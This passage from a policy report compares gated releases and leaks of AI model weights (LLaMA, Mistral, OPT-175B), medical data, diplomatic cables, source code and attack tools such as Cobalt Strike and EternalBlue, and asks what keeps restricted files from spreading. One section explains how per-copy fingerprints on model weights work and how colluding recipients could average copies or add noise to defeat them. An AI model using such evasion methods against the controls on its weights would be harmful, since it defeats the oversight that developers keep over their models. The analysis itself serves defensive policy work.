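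Mistral doesn't seem to have guarded this model carefully. Mensch called it old and said the company had distributed it "quite openly". It was still valuable to outsiders. In early tests by users, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best published model, on most measures, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Somebody had rounded the leaked weights to make them smaller, and another user soon posted a version converted to ordinary precision. The conversion can't recover the detail lost in rounding, but it makes the model easier to train further.

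Mensch apparently left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove them. The files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. A developer that wants a copy removed generally has to ask, because hosting sites don't catch everything that breaks even their own rules. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left plenty of others up.

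### OPT-175B, which may have held

Meta had tried a gated download before LLaMA. In May 2022, Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and offered it to the same kinds of researcher, also under a noncommercial licence. Twelve weeks later, Meta (2022) reported that it had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories.

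Meta said it gave priority to applicants who linked to their earlier publications, wrote from a university or industry laboratory email address, and explained at length what they wanted to do. It said an employee then checked each form for accuracy and consistency before the applicant received a download link. By late July Meta had approved about one request in seven, though some of the others were presumably still waiting.

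OPT-175B had no public leak like LLaMA's, which had a known date and a rush of downloads. But by about October 2023, a Hugging Face account called Neko-Institute-of-Science had posted files labelled as OPT-175B's weights. Nobody seems to have checked publicly whether the files are genuine. If they are not, no unauthorised copy is publicly known. If they are, the time to first leak was 17 months or less, and hardly anyone noticed. More than a year after the upload, six users had liked the page.

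Either way OPT-175B did much better than LLaMA, and the two releases differed in several respects:

| | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release began | 3 May 2022 | 24 February 2023 |
| Approved recipients | 668 organisations after 12 weeks | Not public |
| Number of weights | 175 billion | 7, 13, 33 or 65 billion |
| Equipment | 16 data-centre processors, in Meta's own set-up | A laptop for the smallest version, two weeks after release |
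| Quality | Designed to approximate GPT-3 | Better than GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests |
| Alternatives without an application | Smaller OPT models, soon including one with 66 billion weights | Older and mostly weaker models |
| First known unauthorised copy | Unverified, by about October 2023 | After six or seven days |

Size probably explains much of this. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, and DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-Free* pointed out that few research laboratories could run it. An enthusiast who obtained the file would have had little use for it. The software that later let people run LLaMA on laptops did not exist yet, and even at four bits per weight OPT-175B would need almost 90 gigabytes.

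People also had alternatives to OPT-175B. Anyone could pay to use GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's API. People who needed weights could download the smaller OPT models without applying, and within weeks these included the version with 66 billion weights, as Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* reported. In July 2022 an international group of researchers also published BLOOM, an open model of almost exactly OPT-175B's size, so a later leak of OPT-175B would have given the public another model of a kind it already had.

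Good vetting is the hardest explanation to confirm, though it is the one supporters of gated download would most like to be true. The checks Meta described could show that an applicant was a real researcher with a real project, but not how well the applicant's laboratory protected its files or what a student there might do with them. Meta also claimed to approve LLaMA applicants case by case, and it has not published enough about that process to show that it was laxer.

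A year without a leak would not show whether the recipients were extremely reliable or only fairly reliable. If each of the 668 organisations had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year, there would still be a 51% chance of no leak.

The two releases also fell on either side of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made many people curious about language models. Separating the effect of vetting from the effects of size and demand would require a small, excellent model that many strangers wanted and that carefully chosen recipients kept to themselves for years. In size, quality and demand, OPT-175B is nearly the opposite. It suggests that restricted access can last when few people can use the model, which is little reassurance to a developer whose model is worth stealing.

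### Marking each copy

A small invented example shows how the fingerprints that Seger and colleagues recommend could identify a leaker. A developer picks four weights that have little influence on the model and moves each of them up or down by a tiny amount, in a different pattern for each recipient:

| Recipient | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
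| Ada | up | up | down | down |
| Ben | up | down | up | down |
| Carla | up | up | up | down |
| Dov | down | up | down | up |

If Ada posts her copy, the developer compares it with the original, finds that the four marked weights were shifted up, up, down and down, and looks up which recipient was given that pattern. Four marked weights allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and twenty allow about a million. Ada has no other copy to compare hers with, so she would have to guess where the mark is to remove it.

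Ada and Ben each have a copy of the weights, which the developer has marked by moving certain weights up or down. When they compare copies, only the second and third weights differ, so those must be marked. If they average the two copies, the marks on those weights cancel out, and the developer finds only an upward movement in the first weight and a downward one in the fourth. That pattern fits Ada, Ben and Carla equally well. Ada and Ben could instead choose the higher value for both weights. Their file would then have exactly Carla's pattern, and the developer would wrongly accuse her.

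Longer marks make this much harder. Say that the developer moves 1,000 weights up or down at random for each recipient. To test a leaked file, the developer calculates a score for everyone on the list:

score = average over the marked weights of (movement in the leaked file × movement in the recipient's copy)

Here +1 means a full movement up and −1 means a full movement down. Someone who leaks a copy alone scores 1. Two people who average their copies score about 0.5 each, because their marks agree at roughly half the places and cancel at the rest. Everybody else usually scores within about 0.02 of zero. With 1,000 marks, Ada and Ben could therefore both be identified, even though averaging hid them when there were only four.

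The leakers can obscure the marks by adding random changes to all the weights. If these changes are typically ten times as large as the marks, the scores of innocent recipients spread out to about 0.3 on either side of zero. About six in a hundred innocent recipients would score more than 0.5, and the developer could no longer tell who was guilty. Marking 100,000 weights shrinks the spread to about 0.03 and lets the developer identify the pair again. A model with billions of weights has room for such a mark, and too much noise would spoil the model the leakers want to share.

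A mark is less likely to survive rounding or further training than random noise. Rounding a model to four bits leaves only 16 possible levels for each weight, so a mark much smaller than the gap between two levels mostly disappears. Further training also changes the weights, by amounts that depend on the training rather than on chance. A developer can instead hide the mark in the model's behaviour, for instance by training each copy to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. The developer can then test a suspected leak by asking the question, even if the model is available only through a website. But a leaker who trains the model further might overwrite the answer without knowing what it was.

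The known leaks didn't seriously test any of this. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA files contained a unique identifier that Meta had added to catch leakers. But shawwn found an ordinary download link in an accompanying file, and his account is more reliable because he used the link to download the models. The leaker could have deleted that file and probably left it in through carelessness, so we can learn little from it about whether a mark in the weights would survive an attempt to remove it.

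Mensch said that the leaked Mistral copy was watermarked. Its weights were also rounded, so the watermark may have survived the rounding, or Mistral may have rounded the weights before marking them. Mensch knew within days that the leaker worked for a customer, but he didn't say whether he learned this from the watermark.

Neither company is publicly known to have punished the person responsible. Shawwn thought Meta could easily have identified the LLaMA leaker from the list of links it had issued, and he would have been shocked if it hadn't. Analytics India Magazine saw no action in the first few days, and no lawsuit or culprit's name became public later. The only person Meta's agent is known to have pursued was shawwn, who had passed on files that were already public. Mistral did not name the employee or the customer.

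Either company may have dealt with the matter privately, by ending a contract or complaining to an employer. Both also had reasons to do nothing. A link identifies the application Meta issued it for, but anyone who has the link can use it, as shawwn demonstrated, so an accused researcher could say that a colleague or a thief had taken it. Neither company had suffered much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the leak that Meta was trying to exploit an "open access" niche in the market, CyberScoop reported. Mistral also gave models away and was building its reputation on them, and suing an enthusiast would not have helped it win over the people it wanted as users.

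A developer that considered its model dangerous would have stronger reasons to investigate and sue, and its recipients might be more careful if they knew that. But neither of these leakers seems to have thought much about the risk. One left his own download link in the files, and Mensch attributed the other's leak to enthusiasm. A thief who breaks into a recipient laboratory's computers has even less to fear from a fingerprint, because it would identify the laboratory rather than the thief.

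## Research data and document archives given to approved people

UK Biobank is one of the two medical archives that Özcan and colleagues want AI developers to learn from. It had given out copies of its data for ten years before it found any on a public website. Since 2022 it has found them many times, and in April 2026 sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered participants' records for sale. Between those dates, the archive moved most researchers from downloads to an online platform, so its history allows a comparison of two kinds of restricted release of the same data.

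### Downloads under contract

UK Biobank is a British charity that recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Its access rules are described in UK Biobank (2026), a report by an oversight committee whose members already sat on the charity's other committees. From 2012, an institution that wanted data had to show a record of genuine health research, and staff checked each researcher's background. The institution signed a contract to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended, usually after three years. Biobank removed names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers before sending the data. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

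The first known leaks came from scientists trying to be open about their methods. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some uploaded participants' data with it. Collins (2026), Biobank's chief executive, told participants that the charity first detected this in 2022. The time to first leak was therefore about ten years, though Biobank only later began to search code websites every day and could easily have missed an earlier upload.

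Biobank found many exposures of its data once it searched harder for them. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, by Rocher and Morley, cites a *Guardian* investigation which found that Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices over data on GitHub. One exposed file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants. The University of Portsmouth's article on the April listings, *UK Biobank records listed for sale in China*, mentions a claim of 198 accidental exposures.

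Collins is right to attribute the uploads to "a small proportion" of researchers. Even if a different person caused each of the 198 exposures, that would be less than 1% of the more than 20,000 scientists Biobank has approved. But with that many recipients, a failure rate below 1% still produces almost 200 leaks. Biobank's checks, like Meta's on OPT-175B applicants, could not establish whether a scientist would look through a folder before uploading it.

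UK Biobank added compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and automated daily searches. It also suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless with the data. These measures make new uploads of the data rarer and shorten the time they stay online.

Biobank doesn't know how many of the original copies still exist. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their data, despite reminders. Some may have deleted everything without replying. The contract lets Biobank audit them, and the oversight committee wants it to start doing so. Luc Rocher, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, points out that an audit can't help with data that are already online.

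### A platform without an output check

Biobank first built its online platform because the data had become too big to send. It was sequencing the whole genome of every participant, which would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and most researchers had nowhere to store them. Four companies that helped pay for the sequencing started using the platform in late 2020, and other approved researchers followed in September 2021. The whole-genome data have never been available for download, but approved researchers could download all the other data until the summer of 2024.

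| Period | How approved researchers got the data | What prevented copying |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Downloads | A contract |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Downloads, or the platform; genomes on the platform only | A contract; a technical block for genomes |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exceptions | A block on Biobank's own files, but no inspection of results |
| The plan for late 2026 onwards | The platform | No exports at first, then an output check |

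Biobank made large exceptions to its ban on downloads. In mid-2024 about 3,000 projects held downloaded data, and Biobank let them keep it until their contracts ran out. About 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. Researchers who work with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and Biobank eventually exempted about 200 institutions.

The larger problem was that nobody checked the results users exported from the platform, so the platform was not yet a secure data environment. Biobank marked its own files as non-downloadable, but scientists have to export their results to publish them. Only a rule, backed by training, stopped a user from exporting participants' records labelled as results.

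Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had one. Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and checking their exports by hand would have taken around 80 full-time staff, so Biobank decided to develop an automated system. It was still choosing suppliers in the spring of 2026. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), a submission by the patient privacy group medConfidential, described the platform as operating "seemingly without output checking".

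On 14 April an anonymous researcher emailed Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Over the next few days Biobank's staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, said that at least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba took the listings down, and Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

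Two of the three listings came from people using somebody else's account. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in as a registered colleague. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed participant numbers that Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained when it investigated had gone to a different project, led from Shanghai.

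The committee warns that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little chance to verify them. A hospital that wants its access back has a reason to blame a student or a temporary worker. If the accounts are true, Biobank's vetting worked as designed but did not cover the people who took the data, because Biobank did not know about them. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), one speaker rejected the idea that a few dishonest people were to blame, because the platform had allowed the download.

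Biobank could trace the listings because it gives each project different participant numbers. Its staff matched a few numbers in a screenshot to the project that had received them, and within three days Biobank had written to three hospitals. Seger and colleagues want to use fingerprints to trace model weights in the same way. The numbers worked well for tracing, but they identify a project rather than a person, and in the third case they led to two projects. They also didn't deter the sellers, who may not have known about them or may not have cared what happened to the colleague whose account they had used.

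The owner also has to see a leaked copy before tracing it. Biobank paid a company to watch the internet and the dark web, but neither that company nor Biobank's own controls detected the listings. The committee's independent risk expert thought Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the email. If someone had sold the data privately or kept them, Biobank would have had no leaked copy to match.

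### What removing the names achieved

Biobank's main defence is that the leaked data do not identify anybody. Collins told participants that in 14 years the charity had seen no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". Rocher and Morley answer that records with common medical and demographic details are often unique even without a name. They cite the *Guardian*, which used two easily known facts to pick out a participant in the leaked data. Collins objects that the participant had volunteered those facts to the newspaper.

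The two sides largely agree on how identification works, but how much an acquaintance would have to know remains an open question. Collins accepts that someone with matching information from another source could find a participant. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) makes the same point more harshly, saying that a stranger can't find a participant but someone who knows anything about them can read the rest of their record.

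Someone usually needs to know very little about a volunteer to find their record, as a rough calculation shows. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that the listed data could include sex and month of birth. If the volunteers' birthdays are spread evenly over 30 years, those details divide them into 30 × 12 × 2 = 720 groups of about 700 people each. Suppose that one volunteer in 5,000 had a particular operation in a particular month. The expected number of other people in the same group who also had it that month is 700 ÷ 5,000 = 0.14, and the chance that there are none is about 87%. A colleague who knew the volunteer's birthday and when they had the operation would therefore probably find exactly one record. The colleague would also need to know that the person had joined Biobank, because otherwise the match might be a stranger.

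So removing names protects participants from people who are browsing, but much less from people who know them. Rocher and Morley add that the UK's data regulator treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it with public sources and ordinary detective work. Most participants stayed. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those Biobank could contact.

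Biobank can remove the most sensitive fields from a dataset and keep most of its scientific value. Model weights have no close equivalent to this partial protection. A developer could try something similar by leaving dangerous documents out of the training data, as Thinking Machines suggests, but a leaked model could still do everything the approved researchers' copies could do.

### Repairs and a slow reopening

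On 23 April Biobank suspended the platform, which stopped calculations halfway, and told more than 28,000 researchers. Biobank could suspend the platform in a morning, but it had no control over the copies the hospitals had downloaded.

Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May with a strict limit on the size of exported files. That limit would have been a weak filter, because a table with twenty short entries for each of 500,000 people can fit into 50 megabytes, and legitimate results can be larger. The platform instead stayed shut while Biobank prepared an output check.

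The oversight committee made nine recommendations in June, and Biobank's board accepted them all. The most relevant to leaks are to inspect everything that leaves the platform, get old downloads deleted and audit the results, set up a security team that looks for exposed data, and review how Biobank grants access and punishes misuse. The others concern an outside security review, faster reports to the board and to participants, research into re-identification, and how much risk the charity should accept. The committee also noted that if a researcher trains an AI model on participants' records and takes the model away, someone may be able to prompt it into reproducing those records. An output check will have to deal with this problem.

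Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not take results away. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The return did not begin in September. On 22 October, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote that an outside security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements and that Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health service's data bodies. By December the platform was reopening in stages, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a meeting on what they could take off it.

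The closure lasted more than six months and held up everyone, including the great majority who had done nothing wrong. Louise Thomas, who works on medical imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that doctoral students were stuck and called the recommendations "perhaps unnecessarily strong". Building new ways to analyse images can take months of computing, which she says isn't feasible on the platform, so this work would stop without exemptions. John Danesh, an epidemiologist at Cambridge who sits on Biobank's access committee, argued that unwarranted restriction delays discoveries, a harm people rarely see. The imaging researchers are in much the same position as scientists who need a model's weights, because the more unusual their work is, the less likely the owner's platform is to support it.

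The closure gave UK Biobank a way to press institutions to delete old data. Its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* makes renewed access conditional on an institution having deleted the data from its finished projects. Hospitals and universities that ignored earlier reminders now have a reason to respond. An AI developer could do the same by offering its next model only to laboratories that had deleted the previous one. The developer would receive only a signed statement of deletion, though, and Facebook's experience shows that such statements may be unreliable.

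### Facebook data and a withdrawn face dataset

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends, and Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Within months, Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, although Facebook's rules prohibited this.

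The *Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. In March 2018 the *Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that copies had survived. Facebook had no way to check whether the data had been deleted, and it had little reason to look until the story became a scandal. Kogan would probably have passed stricter vetting too. Vetting forms cover an applicant's affiliation and research purpose, and he was an academic at a leading university with a plausible research interest in the data.

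Another Cambridge project, myPersonality, had gathered personality test results and Facebook data from millions of volunteers, and its managers let other researchers register for access to an anonymised version. About 280 people at nearly 150 institutions did so. In May 2018 *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password had been on GitHub for about four years. A lecturer had apparently given them to students for a course project, and the students had published them with their code. Anyone who found the page could have downloaded data on about three million people, and the number who did is not publicly known.

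People who keep copies of withdrawn data may have no bad intentions. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, for research use. Many of those people did not know they were in it. Microsoft withdrew the collection in 2019 after criticism. Unlike Biobank, Microsoft had not vetted the people who downloaded its data, so the case is evidence about withdrawal rather than vetting.

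In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or either of two other image datasets, one of which its owner had also withdrawn. Data from the two withdrawn datasets remained available, often in cleaned or altered versions that other researchers had posted under new names, and scientists went on using it in hundreds of papers. Most of them were presumably not trying to defy anyone and just needed a standard dataset. People adapt and rename AI models in the same way, so a developer that wants a leaked model back has to look for modified versions as well.

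### Two archives given to journalists

Newspapers have also had to keep files within a small group, and two cases from the early 2010s had very different outcomes. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave the publishing organisation WikiLeaks about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks shared them with a few newspapers, which began publishing selected cables that November with the names of vulnerable people removed. In September 2011, about a year after first sharing the cables with newspapers, WikiLeaks put the complete, unredacted set online.

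WikiLeaks had given the *Guardian* the cables in an encrypted file, and copies of that file had spread on the internet. In February 2011 two of the newspaper's journalists published a book that included the passphrase, which they thought had expired. Both the file and the passphrase were now public, but for months hardly anyone connected them. When people began to do so in August, WikiLeaks decided that there was nothing left to protect. It blamed the *Guardian* for printing the passphrase, and the *Guardian* blamed WikiLeaks for reusing the file.

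In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large archive of secret documents about surveillance. In December of that year, the *Guardian*'s editor said that his paper had published about 1% of the files it had received. More than thirteen years after Snowden handed over the archive, most of it remains unpublished. As far as the public knows, the rest has not leaked, although foreign intelligence services certainly wanted a copy.

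The number of holders explains only part of this, because both archives spread beyond their first recipients. The *Guardian* gave the cables to *The New York Times*, which WikiLeaks had left out, and later gave it a large set of Snowden's documents. Journalists in many countries worked on both archives. But Snowden gave the full archive to very few people, and most of the others saw only selections, so a careless reporter at one newspaper could have exposed only part of it.

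How the files were handled made a bigger difference. The *Guardian* kept its Snowden files on computers that had never been connected to the internet. The encrypted cables were on the public internet, where a single passphrase protected all of them, and the two groups that knew it had different ideas about whether it still mattered. The recipients' wishes probably counted too. Snowden had asked the journalists to publish selectively and hold back what would do harm, and they agreed with him. WikiLeaks was founded to publish secrets, so it had less reason to keep guarding one that was already compromised.

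AI developers can copy some of these precautions by choosing very few recipients and requiring them to use offline computers. They can't release only a selection, because researchers need the complete weights to run the model.

### How the copies got out

The known leaks fall under three causes, although some cases involve more than one:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Biobank data uploaded with code; the myPersonality password; the passphrase for the cables |
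| Misuse by an approved person | Kogan's transfer to Cambridge Analytica |
| Borrowed credentials | Two of the three Biobank listings; anyone who used the myPersonality password |

Carelessness is by far the most common cause of failure. Biobank alone had perhaps 200 careless exposures, compared with three listings offering its records for sale. No outsider is known to have broken into the owner's computers in any of these cases.

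The count exaggerates how much more common carelessness was than deliberate misuse, because careless leaks are easier to find. Careless people leave data in public places under their own names, where an automated search can find it, while people who copy data for money or for a friend try not to attract attention. Biobank's searches turned up many uploads, but it learned of the sales only through an informer. Deliberate misuse also did more harm per case, and one transfer by Kogan involved the data of up to 87 million people.

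The order may well be different for model weights. The most frequent kind of Biobank leak, in which someone accidentally uploads data to a code website along with their analysis, has no direct counterpart for a large model, because 800 gigabytes is too much to upload that way by accident. But a small secret that unlocks large files could still leak like this. The myPersonality password, the passphrase for the cables and the download link that the LLaMA leaker left among his files each fitted on one line.

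Borrowed credentials are harder to guard against than carelessness, since the people involved may see nothing wrong with sharing them. Thomas was shocked that anyone would casually share a login, but a researcher whose student needs the data soon can lend an account in a minute, while formal registration takes longer. The same could happen at any laboratory with approved access to a model.

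## Source code and attack tools under licence or secrecy

Software companies and governments restricted access to files decades before large language models existed, and many of those files leaked. The leaks did very different amounts of harm. Someone who obtains source code, the text that programmers write, has to understand it before they can do much with it, while a finished tool works for anyone who can run it.

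### Unix and a photocopied textbook

AT&T's Bell Labs wrote the Unix operating system and licensed its source code to universities. Dennis Ritchie, who co-created Unix, describes a Dutch university's licence from December 1974 in Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*. The university paid a $150 administrative fee and could use Unix for teaching and research, but its staff and students could not show the code to anyone outside the university. The licence also forbade them to disclose the code's "methods and concepts", which Bell Labs had already published in a journal.

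John Lions taught a course on Unix at the University of New South Wales. In 1976 and 1977 he printed the source code of the system's core with a commentary and offered the book to other licence holders. Ritchie believes the early licence permitted this. AT&T then tightened its terms, and from the Seventh Edition in 1979 universities could no longer use the code in class.

Students photocopied the book instead. Office copiers had just become cheap enough for many people to use, and Publishers Weekly (1999) describes barely legible fifth- and sixth-generation copies that their owners treasured. Lehey (2020) recalls in *Lions notes, early history* that somebody posted the text to an internet discussion group in 1994. In 1996 the Santa Cruz Operation, which had bought the rights to Unix, allowed a publisher to print it.

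The time to general availability was therefore about 20 years, from the 1974 licence to the 1994 posting. The first leak probably came only a few years after the licence, though nobody recorded the first illicit photocopy. The licence allowed any student or employee who needed the code to see it, so the list of licensed universities greatly understates how many people had access.

The copying doesn't seem to have hurt Unix's owners much. To run the code from a photocopy, a reader would have had to type it in, find the rest of the system, and get time on a PDP-11, the minicomputer that Unix ran on. By the time the code was easy to get, it was two decades out of date, and people wanted it mainly to learn from.

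### Windows, leaked in pieces

Microsoft guarded its code more closely than AT&T had, but still showed it to many people. *Microsoft Code in Captivity* (Galli, 2004) quotes a Microsoft manager who said that the company had been sharing Windows source for 13 years. By then, licensees in its main sharing programmes could only browse and search the code on a secured website (Galli, *Microsoft Stands by Its Code*, 2004).

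Mainsoft, which adapted Microsoft programs to run on Unix, had its own copy of the Windows source code. It was one of only two partners in an older programme, and in March 2000 Microsoft extended its access to Windows 2000, as eWeek reported. On 12 February 2004 Microsoft learned that parts of the code for Windows 2000 and an earlier version, NT 4.0, were on the internet. Someone had taken them from a Mainsoft server. Mook (2004), in *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft*, counted 30,915 files, dated July 2000, so the code had stayed private for at most about three and a half years after that date.

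The programme had only two partners. The secured website had many more users, yet Microsoft said the leak had not come through it. The comparison favours hosted access, but it rests on one incident and on Microsoft's own account of it.

A developer who had seen the files told Galli they were only a small part of what was needed to build a working copy of Windows. The leak could still help people find security flaws. Within four days Microsoft was investigating an attack on its browser, Internet Explorer, that someone had apparently devised by studying the code. Microsoft (2004) said it had already found the flaw itself and fixed it in the newest version, and told users of older versions to upgrade.

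One man, William Genovese, went to prison over the leak. He had offered the code on his website for $20, and his buyers included an investigator working for Microsoft and an undercover FBI agent. He was sentenced to 24 months, although prosecutors said other people had taken the code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison* (2006). As with LLaMA, the person the owner is known to have pursued had redistributed files that were already public.

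A much larger leak followed on 24 September 2020, when a 4chan user posted a 42.9-gigabyte file that included the source code of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. The leaker said the files had circulated privately for years, according to Engadget's *Windows XP source code leak sheds light on Microsoft's OS history*. If that is true, the code first leaked years before the public could get it, and Microsoft either did not know about the leak or did not disclose it.

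This time the flaws would mostly go unpatched, because Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned about this in *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable*. In its survey of American organisations, 11% of medical imaging devices still ran Windows XP, and hospitals can't easily update scanners. The danger was real, but Unit 42 cited no attack that used the leaked code, and it recommended its own company's products as protection.

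Attackers rarely explain how they found a flaw, so the lack of known attacks doesn't prove that the leak was harmless. But people had already recorded 741 flaws in Windows XP, presumably finding most of them without the source, so the leak gave attackers another way to find flaws they could already look for. Sun Microsystems had been relaxed about this risk for years. It let hundreds of academic institutions download the source of its Solaris operating system for $100, and its chief technology officer told Galli that readers' suggestions had made the product more secure.

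### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a tool for testers hired to attack a client's computers and report what they managed to do. It dates from 2012 and now belongs to the security company Fortra. A tester installs a small program called Beacon on a machine he has broken into, and the program then receives commands from a server he controls. Criminals also need this ability to control machines remotely. Fortra checks customers before it sells to them and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls.

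The checks have not kept Cobalt Strike from criminals, who can download cracked copies, in which someone has disabled the licence control. In 2022 Google identified 34 cracked versions (The Hacker News, 2022). The developer had released the oldest in November 2012, and the newest was only slightly behind the version on sale in 2022. Google knew when each version went on sale but not when someone first cracked it, so the time to first leak is unclear.

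A Google engineer quoted by Bitdefender called the cracked copies "just as powerful" as the paid ones, except that their users couldn't easily upgrade. Even outdated copies could do serious damage. According to Microsoft, criminals used an old cracked copy in a 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft also saw hackers working in the interests of China, Russia, Iran and Vietnam use cracked copies.

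On 31 March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers behind these attacks. The three organisations reported the servers to the companies whose networks they used, and sent copyright complaints. Police forces joined the effort in 2024 with a coordinated operation that flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries and got 593 of them taken down. By early 2025, Fortra reported, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years, and a copy typically lasted less than two weeks after detection.

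This is the most successful attempt to reverse a leak among the software cases, but attackers still use Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future, which tracks attackers' servers, reported in its *2025 Year in Review* that Cobalt Strike still made up about half of the offensive security tools it detected. That share was falling, partly because Recorded Future had started looking for more tools. Fortra counted copies and Recorded Future measured a share, so they could both be right. Criminals may also have moved to other tools, in which case victims benefited less than the 80% figure suggests.

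The campaign worked because investigators can detect Cobalt Strike while it is being used. The server that controls Beacon has to be on the internet, where they can find it and ask the hosting company to shut it down. Investigators removed servers and download pages but couldn't delete the files on criminals' own computers. A criminal who has kept a copy can install it on another server the same day, so Fortra has to keep searching indefinitely. Someone who runs a leaked model on private hardware doesn't need to connect it to anything, so a developer would have much less to search for.

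### The NSA's tools

The US National Security Agency built attack tools for its own use and had no reason to share them outside government. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency kept the flaw from Microsoft for five years, even though some of its staff thought the company should know, according to a *Washington Post* story summarised by SC Magazine.

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish tools stolen from the agency, and offered the rest to the highest bidder. When and how they got the files is not publicly established. The agency learned of the theft and told Microsoft about the flaw. The rest happened quickly:

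| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a repair for the flaw |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue with a large set of other tools |
| 12 May | WannaCry, ransomware that spreads by means of EternalBlue, strikes worldwide |

The WannaCry attack began 28 days after a tool it used was published. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,494 cancelled appointments. It would have done more damage if a security researcher had not activated a kill switch in the program on the evening the attack began. Another attack that year, NotPetya, used some of the same stolen tools, and Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack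 at billions of dollars.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows without the patch or in a version that Microsoft no longer supported, even though the health service's IT body had sent out alerts in March and April. If a model's weights are held back while defenders prepare, thousands of organisations will need time to install patches after they are written, and some hospitals had not managed this in two months.

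At least one other group also had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes hackers who were using a version of one tool by 31 March 2016, more than a year before its publication. Axios links the hackers to China. Their version differed from the one that leaked, and Symantec thinks they may have rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an NSA attack, though it can't rule out theft or an insider. If they did, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, and better security on its own computers would not have prevented the copying.

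Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compares the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the danger, because a missile can be fired only once and can't be copied.

### MCNP, a nuclear code with thousands of users

MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactors and plan radiation treatments. The US government controls its export, and the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory approves each user. RSICC has given out more than 23,000 copies since 2010, over a quarter of them to foreign organisations. MCNP is one of the most widely distributed and longest-running gated downloads.

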